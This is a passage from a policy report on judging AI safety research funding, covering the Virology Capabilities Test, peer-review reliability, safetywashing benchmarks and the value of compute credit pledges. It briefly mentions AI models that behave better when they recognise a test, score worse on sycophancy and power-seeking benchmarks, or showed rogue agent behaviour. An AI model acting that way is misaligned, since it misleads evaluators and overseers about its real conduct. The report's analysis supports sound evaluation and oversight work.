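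Evaluators also have no agreed unit for measuring reduced risk. Researchers running a vaccine trial can compare infection rates between two groups, but much AI safety research tries to prevent disasters that have never happened, so there are no rates to compare.

Funders can judge research by its outputs, its uptake and its effect on risk. Outputs are the papers, code and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that a project produces. Uptake is the use that developers, governments or other researchers make of them. An effect on risk is a change in the chance or severity of harm. For example, a test result might lead a developer to strengthen a safeguard. Anyone can count outputs, and funders can trace uptake with some work. Claims about risk usually rest on argument, so funders have to rely on evidence of outputs and uptake, which is easier to get.

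### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the AI Safety Fund supported in its first round, is a good case to study because there is a public record of what happened well after its publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the test to find out whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Much of the skill needed for this work is hard to learn from books or the internet, which has limited how many people can misuse dangerous viruses.

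Each question in the test presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio developed the test with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Many of the 322 original questions include an image. These images include original photographs and micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Forum makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on the subject.

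When the test came out, several AI models outscored most of the virologists. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* gives a later score of 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score as 21.1 percent on the questions without images. The two percentages may come from different sets of questions, so the gap is only approximate.

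The full test has also shrunk by 43 questions since 2025, to 279, according to the November 2026 report on Beam, an AI model. Beam answered only the 107 questions that don't need images. On a test that short, a model that scores 50 percent has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

There is good evidence that others have adopted the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), as quoted by TakeoverBench, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Beam's developers also used it. SecureBio has run it on an unreleased model, which scored higher than any other the organisation had tested. SecureBio's public dashboard covers its tests of models from nine companies over more than three years, but doesn't show that all nine use the results.

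An effect on risk is much harder to establish. The Beam report describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused to answer between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two related biology tests. Refusals are a safeguard if users can't easily get around them, but they don't show whether developers added this safeguard because of VCT scores or would have done so anyway. To credit the VCT, an outsider would need a record of a decision that changed because of a score.

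The AI Safety Fund can fairly claim credit for helping to pay for a test that leading developers use. It shares that credit with SecureBio, the virologists and the Center for AI Safety, which published the report on the test with SecureBio. How much difference the funding made is uncertain, because developers needed tests of this kind and could have paid for one themselves. They might then have built several private tests whose scores nobody could compare. The Forum may therefore have contributed more by giving competitors a common test than by providing money.

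A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing how dangerous models are once they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public question sets about biological risk, although the VCT was still an exception.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The AI Safety Fund's second grant to SecureBio fits this shift, since it pays for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

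The laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio should provide more direct evidence. It gives one group of novices an AI model and the other only the internet, then compares how many in each group complete a multi-step laboratory procedure. A higher completion rate in the AI group would show that AI helps people do the work, although most people who can complete one procedure are still far from able to build a weapon.

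### Why rewarding papers can reduce checking

Funders can make things worse by responding to this uncertainty in the easiest way, which is to reward what they can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

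In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The employer can measure only the first, and pays a fixed salary *β* plus a bonus *α* for each unit of it. The worker's payoff is

*β* + *αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

Here *C* is the personal cost of working, which depends only on total effort. The last term is the cost of uncertain pay, where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

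If the worker moves an hour from the second task to the first, *C* stays the same and pay rises by *α*. So even a small bonus draws all the effort into the first task. With no bonus, the worker does not care how the hours are divided and might as well follow the employer's wishes. A fixed salary can then be the best contract, even though the employer can measure one task accurately. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for time.

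Suppose a research group will work 12 months on a fixed salary. A new paper takes two months, and so does a careful replication (a repeat of a published experiment to see whether the result holds). An unchecked paper is worth 2 units to the field because readers can't rely on it, while a successfully replicated paper is worth 10. For simplicity, suppose every replication succeeds. If the funder asks for three papers and a replication of each, the group produces 30 units of value.

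The funder adds a bonus of $4,000 per paper. The group stops replicating and uses the 12 months to write six papers. It would also work extra months if paid enough: $1,000 for the thirteenth, $2,000 for the fourteenth, $3,000 for the fifteenth and $4,000 for the sixteenth. A seventh paper costs the group $3,000 and earns $4,000, so the group writes it. An eighth would cost $7,000, so the group stops at seven. The group works longer and more than doubles the number of papers it writes, but their total value falls to 14.

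| Arrangement | Papers | Replications | Value | Bonuses paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group on a fixed salary | 3 | 3 | 30 | $0 |
| One group with a bonus per paper | 7 | 0 | 14 | $28,000 |
| Two groups on fixed salaries | 6 | 6 | 60 | $0 |
| One group with a bonus per paper, another on a salary to replicate | 7 | 6 | 62 | $28,000 |

The last row reflects another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusions, that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The bonus then does no harm, because the group that receives it has no replications to neglect, but in this example $28,000 buys only two more units of value.

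Real researchers are less mercenary than this. Most care whether their results are true, and a scientist whose papers keep failing replication will lose the respect of colleagues. A small bonus would probably shift only some of their effort. Safety funds also rarely pay by the paper. The reward is more often the next grant, which distorts effort in the same way if the funder bases renewals on a list of publications. A fund that wanted careful work could tell applicants that it will read two papers of their choice and ignore the rest.

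### Whether experts can pick good research in advance

Even if counting results afterwards is misleading, relying on experts to choose good projects at the start may not work better. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

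Each reviewer scored consistently, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score. Discussion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier experiment by the same team, presented in Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A different panel would therefore probably have reached a different consensus.

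The main reply is that Pier and colleagues used only good applications. The NIH had funded all 25, so they differed little in quality. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) tested how much this matters with two sets of reviews that included rejected proposals. One covered 72 applications to a biomedical programme, and the other covered 2,076 applications to the NIH. Reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal, was 0.37 in the first set and 0.34 in the second. When they left out about the lowest-rated 30 percent of proposals, their estimate fell to zero, as in the 2018 study.

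Averaging several reviews makes the score more reliable. If one review has reliability *R*, the average of *n* reviews has reliability

*nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

With *R* at 0.34 and three reviewers, this gives 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Erosheva and colleagues consider that good.

A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the funders' usual three to five reviewers raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. These figures are fairly close to the American ones, but the study's threshold for good reliability is 0.75, which would take eight to 14 reviewers per application.

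In the same study, stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of harsh scoring, explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Replacing or retraining the harshest reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Reviewers a funder had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than the average, perhaps because they noticed problems on which specialists differ.

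Other studies mostly fit the view that reviewers recognise weak proposals better than they rank strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top ones. An exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found high agreement among experts assessing proposals for a large European programme, even before they met to discuss them.

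These studies come from outside AI safety, but they suggest how much to trust each stage of a funding competition. The Alignment Project's reviewers were probably quite good at removing the weakest applications, even in a week. The choice of 60 projects from the shortlist of 101 deserves less confidence, and a different panel might have chosen rather differently. An average of conflicting opinions about strong proposals may also carry little information, which gives some support to methods such as the S-process, in which one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded.

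The members of a panel can also agree and all be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* addresses accuracy more directly, and its title states the result. But productivity is measured by counting outputs, so even a perfect judge of importance might do badly on that test.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Anyone with access to the model and the test can check a benchmark score, which is an advantage over papers and opinions. But a more capable model may score higher on a "safety" test without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

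They first gave each model a single capability score by combining its results on a dozen ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models they studied, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety benchmarks, adjusted so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100 percent that one reversed the other.

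| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
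| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as those tests were. A developer could have improved its scores on all four just by training a larger model. On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a badly designed test could also have one.

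A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. A model that states fewer falsehoods may well cause fewer accidents. But grants to improve such a property may add little, since companies will keep training larger models whether or not anyone gives a grant. If truthfulness scores rise with every new model, a funder can't take credit for the increase. A similar problem arises when a company decides which of its computing jobs to count as safety work.

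The study also suggests how to test a grant's contribution. One of its measures, the Brier score, checks whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, so differences in the score mostly reflected differences in accuracy. It can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on a single model. A funder should therefore ask for results with and without the new method on the same model, not for a comparison with last year's model.

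The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, that newer ones have long since overtaken. A model that can recognise a test might also behave better during it, which could change the correlations for behaviour. More recent biological testing differs in that a higher VCT score is a warning, so a developer can't present it as progress on safety. SecureBio reports on its dashboard that leading models have passed the experts' scores and are still improving.

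A low score can also be misleading when refusals hide part of a model's knowledge. Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 did better on the questions they answered than they did overall. An evaluator should report refusals separately from wrong answers, because a user who gets past the refusals will have access to all of the model's knowledge.

### What automated research does to paper counts

Counting papers was already a poor measure when each one took months of human work. Scientific American reports that the AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, produced a passable paper in 15 hours. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, estimated the cost at around $140. A graduate student might need a semester to write a first paper of that standard. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the work, said the approach had no real novelty.

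An average first-round grant from the AI Safety Fund, about $333,000, would pay for nearly 2,400 papers at $140 each, so the number of papers is now a poor measure of effort. The incentive problem also gets worse. In the earlier example, the $4,000 bonus was worth earning only until the extra months of work became too tiring. A group that can produce a paper for $140 gains $3,860 on each one, so it has little reason to stop.

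Submissions of safety research are already increasing. *An analysis of AI generated content* looks at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The workshop's 2026 edition received more than twice as many submissions as the previous one, only seven months earlier. Some of this could reflect growing interest in the field, so the increase alone doesn't measure automation.

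Journals have had a similar surge. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) argues that software for detecting AI text treats the symptoms, and that the deeper question is whether peer review can still hold researchers accountable. If the number of papers grows faster than the number of competent reviewers, each paper gets less attention. This makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality at a time when funders need better evidence.

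Automation could also make replication much less work, because a system that can run an experiment from a written description can often rerun a published one. Other checks will still take a lot of work, such as deciding whether an experiment tested the right thing or whether its result matters outside the laboratory. A good paper is still worth as much to a funder as before, but the length of a publication list is much weaker evidence that it contains one.

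### What funders could do instead

With preregistered milestones, researchers write down before they begin what they will test and what result would count against their idea. Hesselberg and colleagues did this, and independent reviewers approved their plan before the analysis. The data supported only four of their 15 predictions, showed no clear effect for seven, and pointed in the opposite direction for four. Without the registered plan, they could easily have written a paper about only the four successes.

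Preregistration takes time at the start, for both the researchers and whoever approves the plan. Like the Alignment Project's ban on changing funded activities, it is also poorly suited to exploratory work. The best solution is to let teams change the plan if they publish the change and the reason. Hesselberg and colleagues did this, and also disclosed an error they had found in their original code.

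A replication budget addresses the multitask problem by paying a separate team for the neglected work. Setting aside 5 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would provide £1.35 million, at the cost of about three average grants. The main difficulty is that by the time a second team has repeated an experiment, the developer may have replaced the model, and few people will care whether the result held for the old one. A fund should therefore spend this money on the few findings that other researchers or developers already rely on. For theoretical work, it could pay someone to check the proofs.

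Independent experts could also review the research two or three years after it ends. They could read the finished work instead of a plan, and see who had used it. Three reviewers for each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants would mean 180 reviews. If finished research were as hard to judge as a Norwegian grant proposal, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take between 480 and 840 reviews. A fund could save money by reviewing a random sample of projects. A more serious problem is that AI safety is a small field, so the people best able to judge a project may be friends, rivals or future employers of the researchers. The reviews would also usually come too late to help with the next grant.

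Prizes avoid much of the guesswork because the funder pays only for a result, but they shift the risk to the researchers. Suppose an attempt costs $150,000 and has a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million. The average winnings are $200,000, more than the attempt costs, but four teams in five lose everything they spent. A large company can afford that, while a small non-profit would probably not enter. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is the cost of uncertain pay. A prize also needs a definition of success that contestants can't game. A prize would work well for proving a stated theorem or breaking a particular safeguard, but one for "making AI safer" would probably reward a benchmark score.

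The easiest change would be to publish an account of every project, including the failures. The UK coalition already requires a final report from each team, so most of the writing is already done. If preparing each report for publication took another week, 60 projects would need a little over a year of one person's time. But readers may abandon a good idea because one team tested it badly. Publishing the code and data, except where the details could help someone cause harm, would help readers tell a careful negative result from a careless one.

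The AI Safety Fund's 2025 reports covered the results of only two projects. The fund could start with a page on each of its 23 grants, giving the original question, the answer and who has used that answer.

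## Compute pledged as credits, 2024 to 2026

Technology companies pledged computing power or software to researchers three times between 8 and 15 October 2026. On 8 October, eleven firms pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, the US programme for AI in science. On 14 October, the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million to safety research in the United Kingdom, and the next day another group of companies made pledges to European scientists.

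Only NVIDIA's pledge was for AI safety. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the pledge is worth nearly seven times the Alignment Project's £27 million. NVIDIA stated it in dollars rather than computing time, so how much time researchers get will depend on terms that NVIDIA has not yet settled.

### How a credit becomes machine time

The basic conversion is a division. If a pledge provides *B* dollars a year, storage and other charges take *S* dollars, and an accelerator-hour costs *p*, the number of hours is

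*H* = (*B* − *S*) / *p*

A year has 8,760 hours, so *H* / 8,760 is the number of chips that could run all year. The table gives this number for $50 million a year, the annual value of NVIDIA's pledge, assuming no other charges. The prices are illustrative.

| Price per accelerator-hour | Hours for $50 million | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 20 million | about 2,280 |
| $5 | 10 million | about 1,140 |
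| $10 | 5 million | about 570 |

A pledge of a given dollar amount buys four times as much compute at the lowest price as at the highest, and the giver often chooses the price. Cloud companies publish list prices, but a large customer with a long contract usually pays less, and the provider's own cost is lower still. Suppose the list price is $5 an hour, a large customer pays $3, and an extra hour costs the provider $1.50. A $50 million pledge at list price then provides 10 million hours. A university with a good contract could have bought those hours for $30 million, and the provider spends only $15 million to supply them. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the pledge costs the provider little more than the electricity.

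For researchers, the $30 million figure is the most useful because it is what they would have had to pay for the compute. The $15 million figure better measures the company's generosity. A company that publishes only the $50 million figure has not lied, but readers who compare it with a $50 million cash grant will greatly overestimate the pledge's value.

A lower hourly price is not always a better deal either, because chips of different generations run at different speeds. Suppose the $10 chip runs a team's program five times as fast as the $2.50 chip. Then 5 million hours on the newer chip are worth 25 million on the older one. The same money would buy only 20 million hours on the older chip, so the newer chip is the better buy. If another team's program runs only twice as fast on the newer chip, perhaps because it spends most of its time waiting for data, those 5 million hours are worth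 10 million on the older chip, which is then the better buy. A pledge therefore needs to name the chip and, ideally, let researchers choose it.

Teams also spend some of their credits on storage and data transfer. A team that stores 100 terabytes at $20 per terabyte a month would spend $24,000 a year, nearly half of a $50,000 credit. If the provider charges $50 per terabyte to copy data out, moving the archive to a university's own machines would cost another $5,000. Safety researchers who save many versions of a model, to see when a bad behaviour first appears during training, can easily build up an archive this large.

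Credits also tend to expire. Suppose a team has $50,000 in credits to use within a year and plans to spend $5,000 a month from the third month. If hiring takes three months longer than expected, the team can use only $35,000 before the credits expire, though the provider can still report that it gave $50,000.

A credit balance may not guarantee that a machine is available when a team needs one. Providers often sell cheaper hours but reserve the right to interrupt a job when another customer needs the chips. The job then restarts from its last saved point, and if interruptions waste a fifth of the work, 10 million hours yield only 8 million useful ones. Interruptions hardly matter for short experiments, but they can ruin a long training run before a conference deadline.

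The last constraint is the number of researchers, whose salaries can't be paid with credits. If the average researcher kept eight chips busy day and night, using 1,140 chips would take about 140 researchers, some of whom would need experience running jobs across many machines. If a donor gives only compute, much of it may go unused, even though researchers elsewhere are short of chips.

### NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers

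NVIDIA promised $50 million in compute access each year for five years to support research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* linked the pledge to growing scrutiny of AI safety after Anthropic, OpenAI and others disclosed cases of rogue behaviour by their agents.

NVIDIA named three recipients. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI systems. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety and security community, so the three named institutions will share less than $25 million a year and could get much less. In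 its announcement, the company did not explain how other researchers can apply or who will choose among them. It also did not mention a role for the UK AI Security Institute, which already has a list of vetted projects and the staff to assess more.

Probably not all of this is safety research in a narrow sense. NVIDIA said the computing would be dedicated to agentic safety and security, but it also described the three institutions' share as covering "fundamental agentic foundation models". A new design for AI systems might make them safer, more capable, or both. Under the rule Dean and Larsen propose for company accounts, work that advances both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. NVIDIA could settle this by publishing its own rule before the first allocations.

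British members of NVIDIA's network of cloud partners will provide the computing to researchers on machines in the United Kingdom. NVIDIA has not named the providers and said that their selection, the technical architecture and the commercial terms were still "to be agreed". Its announcement did not include a chip type, hourly price or start date.

A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the obstacle. NVIDIA (2025) announced a year earlier that it and its partners, including the British company Nscale, would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in the country. Even at $2.50 an hour, the safety pledge would occupy only about 2 percent of them. If the partners have built even a small part of what they planned, they have enough chips for the researchers.

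The commercial terms matter more. NVIDIA said that it would "fund" the access, which suggests that it will pay the cloud companies. If it pays them the full $50 million a year in cash, invoices can confirm the donation's value. But these companies are also NVIDIA's customers, so they might supply the hours cheaply in return for better prices on chips, or spend NVIDIA's payments on more of its hardware. In either case, the donation would cost NVIDIA less than $250 million, though researchers would lose nothing as long as they got the hours.

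Over five years, the rule for setting the price could matter as much as the starting price. Suppose an hour costs $5 in the first year and the market price falls by 20 percent each year. If the agreement follows the market price, the annual $50 million buys 10 million hours in the first year and about 24 million in the fifth, or 82 million in total. If the agreement fixes the price at $5, researchers get only 50 million hours. A fixed price would protect them if the market price rose. Researchers would do best with a maximum price that falls whenever the market price does.

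NVIDIA also has an interest in the subject, because it expects some of the research to use OpenShell, its open software for running agents securely, and its Sentry reference design. A company has good reason to want experts to test its security tools, and the flaws they find could be valuable to everyone who uses those tools. But a researcher who depends on NVIDIA for computing may hesitate to publish harsh criticism of its software. As with the AI Safety Fund, a written right to publish would help, as would leaving the selection to people outside the company.

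In the legal notice at the end of the announcement, NVIDIA lists the "value, funding, timing, delivery and use of compute contributions" among its expectations, says these may turn out differently, and disclaims any obligation to update them. American listed companies routinely add such notices, so this is no sign of bad faith. But the announcement is not a contract, and for now the pledge remains at the stage that the World Bank calls an expression of intent. The agreements with the cloud partners and universities will show what NVIDIA owes.

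### Smaller schemes for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety describes its cluster by the number of chips, which avoids most of these valuation problems. The cluster's 256 A100 chips could provide about 2.2 million accelerator-hours a year if they ran constantly. At $5 per accelerator-hour, NVIDIA's pledge would supply more than four times as many chips, and they would probably be newer. Users of the cluster have no balance to run down but must queue when demand is too high, which suits researchers who can wait and whose needs are unpredictable. A researcher with credits may get a machine at once but run out of credits halfway through a project, so credits are better for people who know exactly what they want to run.

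A small credit can be enough if it fits the work. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). The maximum grant is a thousandth of what NVIDIA promised for one year. At the illustrative prices above, $50,000 would rent eight chips for 26 to 104 days.

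Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several experiments that suit this kind of support. A team could fine-tune a model on defensive cybersecurity skills, then measure how much the training helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. Another could build safeguards into a model and test whether they survive training meant to remove them. A third could filter dangerous material out of the training data and check what harmful skills the model can still learn.

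These studies need many short training runs. If each run cost $200, a $50,000 grant would pay for 250, enough to test five models against five kinds of attack, with ten repeats of each. Ordinary access to a finished chatbot would not be enough, because the researchers have to change the model. Training a large model from scratch on filtered data would be a more convincing test of whether filtering works, but $50,000 would be far too little for that.

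Thinking Machines Lab has its own reasons to support this research. It had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and would benefit from evidence that companies can release such models safely. Researchers who receive grants in Tinker credits also learn to use the company's product. The credits are just as useful to a team that needs them, but they probably cost the company less than their face value.

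### What the science pledges show about reporting

The Genesis Mission pledges are almost ten times as large as NVIDIA's British one, but the public knows even less about their terms. NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, and six other firms between $50 million and $100 million each. NVIDIA and AMD pledged more than 60 percent of the total. Both are mainly chipmakers, so it is particularly unclear what a "credit" from them would buy. Some of their contribution could be software, which costs almost nothing to copy and which they can value at any list price they choose.

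The total is hard to interpret without a delivery period. If all $2.4 billion went on computing at $5 per chip per hour, it would pay for about 55,000 chips for one year or 11,000 for five. The pledges also include software tools, so the real numbers would be lower, but outsiders cannot work out by how much.

Press reports can easily misdescribe such pledges as cash. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* correctly described the contributions as tools and credits in its headline, but then reported that the companies were "putting more money into" the programme. The White House said its whole package of science initiatives that day was worth more than $6 billion. If this total includes the companies' pledges, as The Vanguard USA's description suggests, up to two-fifths of it is credits and tools.

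Readers might count the pledge from Amazon Web Services (AWS) twice. MeriTalk lists $50 million from AWS among the Genesis pledges, then separately reports the company's three-year scheme offering up to $50 million in credits. These are probably the same money, since the sums match and AWS announced both on the same day, but MeriTalk does not connect them.

Companies may also receive public money through the programme they support. FedScoop reports that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for a $293 million Genesis funding round, and that more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the 278 team awards. Their involvement can help the research, because companies have machines and engineers that universities lack. But if a firm gave a project $1 million in credits and the project spent $1 million of its federal grant on the firm's cloud service, the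 firm would have made a donation and a sale of equal size. A reader would need to see both to judge how much the firm had added.

The European pledges are much smaller, but some are easier to check. The European Commission collects them under RAISE. The European Union's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) had described RAISE as a virtual institute for pooling AI resources and called for a pledge campaign with businesses. Participants have to show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission plans to present pledges and progress at later summits, according to The Brussels Times. Those progress reports will be informative only if the original pledges were specific.

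Frontiers, a scientific publisher, made the most specific pledge examined here. It will use AI to help prepare 1,000 research datasets for reuse and award 100 publication grants within 12 months (*Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support*, 2026). Frontiers values this at more than €1.6 million "in equivalent services". That value is open to doubt, because software does much of the work and may cost the company far less. The Commission can still check the pledge in October 2027 by counting the datasets and grants.

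Google offered $3 million in cloud credits and access to specialised scientific models for up to 200 researchers. If all 200 places were filled and the credits divided equally, each researcher would get $15,000, enough to run one chip for about four months at $5 an hour. BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources* reports that the Commission will choose the researchers independently. This is a good safeguard, and NVIDIA could copy it in Britain.

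The publisher Elsevier promised 4,000 free licences for its AI products and an estimated €1 million a year in services and funding. In *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026), it divided the licences equally among four products but did not specify how long they would last, so they could be anything from a one-month free trial to a substantial gift of five years' access. Elsevier also counted its participation in AIRIS, which the EU's own research programme funds, toward the €1 million a year. It may well contribute more to AIRIS than the EU pays for, but only the excess would be additional. Elsevier said it would refine the details with the Commission in the weeks after the summit, so it could still settle both points.

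Contributors to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the United States made pledges in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Voltage Park promised one million hours on H100 chips, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits. At the illustrative prices, Voltage Park's hours would be worth between $2.5 million and $10 million, and Microsoft's credits would buy between 2 million and 8 million hours. Microsoft therefore promised two to eight times as much, assuming that both prices refer to the same chip. Tracing what happened to either pledge would require knowing how much compute NAIRR allocated to projects and how much they used, not just the number of users.

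### A public ledger of compute pledges

Many of these problems would disappear if each administrator kept a public ledger with one row per pledge. Each row would need only a few entries, most of which the donor has to settle anyway before anyone can use the compute. The table shows these entries for NVIDIA's pledge as the company announced it.

| Entry | NVIDIA's UK pledge, October 2026 |
|---|---|
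| Giver, provider and recipients | NVIDIA is the giver. It has not named the providers, and it has named three recipients who will get less than half |
| Who chooses the projects | No information |
| Type of chip and number of hours, or the price list for credits | No information |
| Basis of the dollar value: list price, negotiated price or cost | No information |
| Start date, end date and amount due each year | $50 million a year for five years, with no start date |
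| What happens to unused amounts | No information |
| Charges for storage and moving data | No information |
| Rule for eligible work | Agentic safety and security, with no rule for borderline cases |
| Overlap with other pledges or public contracts | No information |
| Amounts allocated, used and expired, updated every year | Nothing to report yet |

The gaps are understandable in an announcement made before NVIDIA had chosen its providers. They would be much harder to excuse a year later.

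The final row would be the most useful. Suppose the administrator reports after a year that it allocated $40 million of the $50 million and that researchers used $24 million. The $10 million it never allocated would suggest that selection was too slow or too strict, or that too few people applied. The $16 million that projects received but did not use would suggest problems within the teams, such as late hiring, unsuitable chips or long queues. The two shortfalls need different solutions, and readers could not tell which to try from the $24 million figure alone.

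The ledger should give usage in both dollars and hours so that readers can calculate the real price. If researchers used $24 million in credits and got 3 million hours, the real price was $8 an hour. If NVIDIA had valued its pledge at $5 an hour, readers would know that storage charges or a higher price had reduced the computing researchers got by more than a third.

Publishing this would add little work for researchers. The providers already meter usage to deduct it from each balance, and the administrator could publish totals for each pledge without revealing what any team was working on. Outsiders would still have to trust the providers' figures unless someone checked the underlying logs.

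The administrator should also keep old entries visible when a company changes its terms. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to superintelligence alignment. A year later, it described the same pledge as covering safety work across the company. With a dated ledger, anyone could have compared the two versions and asked when the pledge changed, who approved the change, and how much of the original promise was still owed.

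## Auditing how much compute goes to safety research: proposals of 2025 and 2026

A ledger of compute pledges is only as reliable as the figures companies enter in it. This became a bigger problem in 2026, when researchers proposed that governments require AI developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. An auditor would have to measure a developer's total compute and how much of it went to safety research, and decide whether the developer had labelled its work honestly.

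### Proposals that depend on an audit

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests that the US government eventually require leading developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that the rule would do little harm even if companies spent all the compute set aside for safety on capabilities.

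Developers could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to a stock-market filing that the economist Li Gan cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The starting share of five percent would be $278 million for that quarter, more than NVIDIA has promised British researchers over five years.

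In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers should improve their models more slowly. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation with speed limits, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

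Such a waiting period might gain little time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which he expects would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. During the wait, a developer could still use its chips for capability research assisted by older models. Outsiders could confirm the wait from dates alone, but they would need compute records to tell whether the developer had used the time for safety research.

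Lifland would rather cap the compute that developers use for AI research, and auditors would need the same records to check a cap. IFP, an American think tank, proposes policies that encourage developers to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing models, but only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Someone would also have to check where those resources went.

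### Gan's model of a developer's compute

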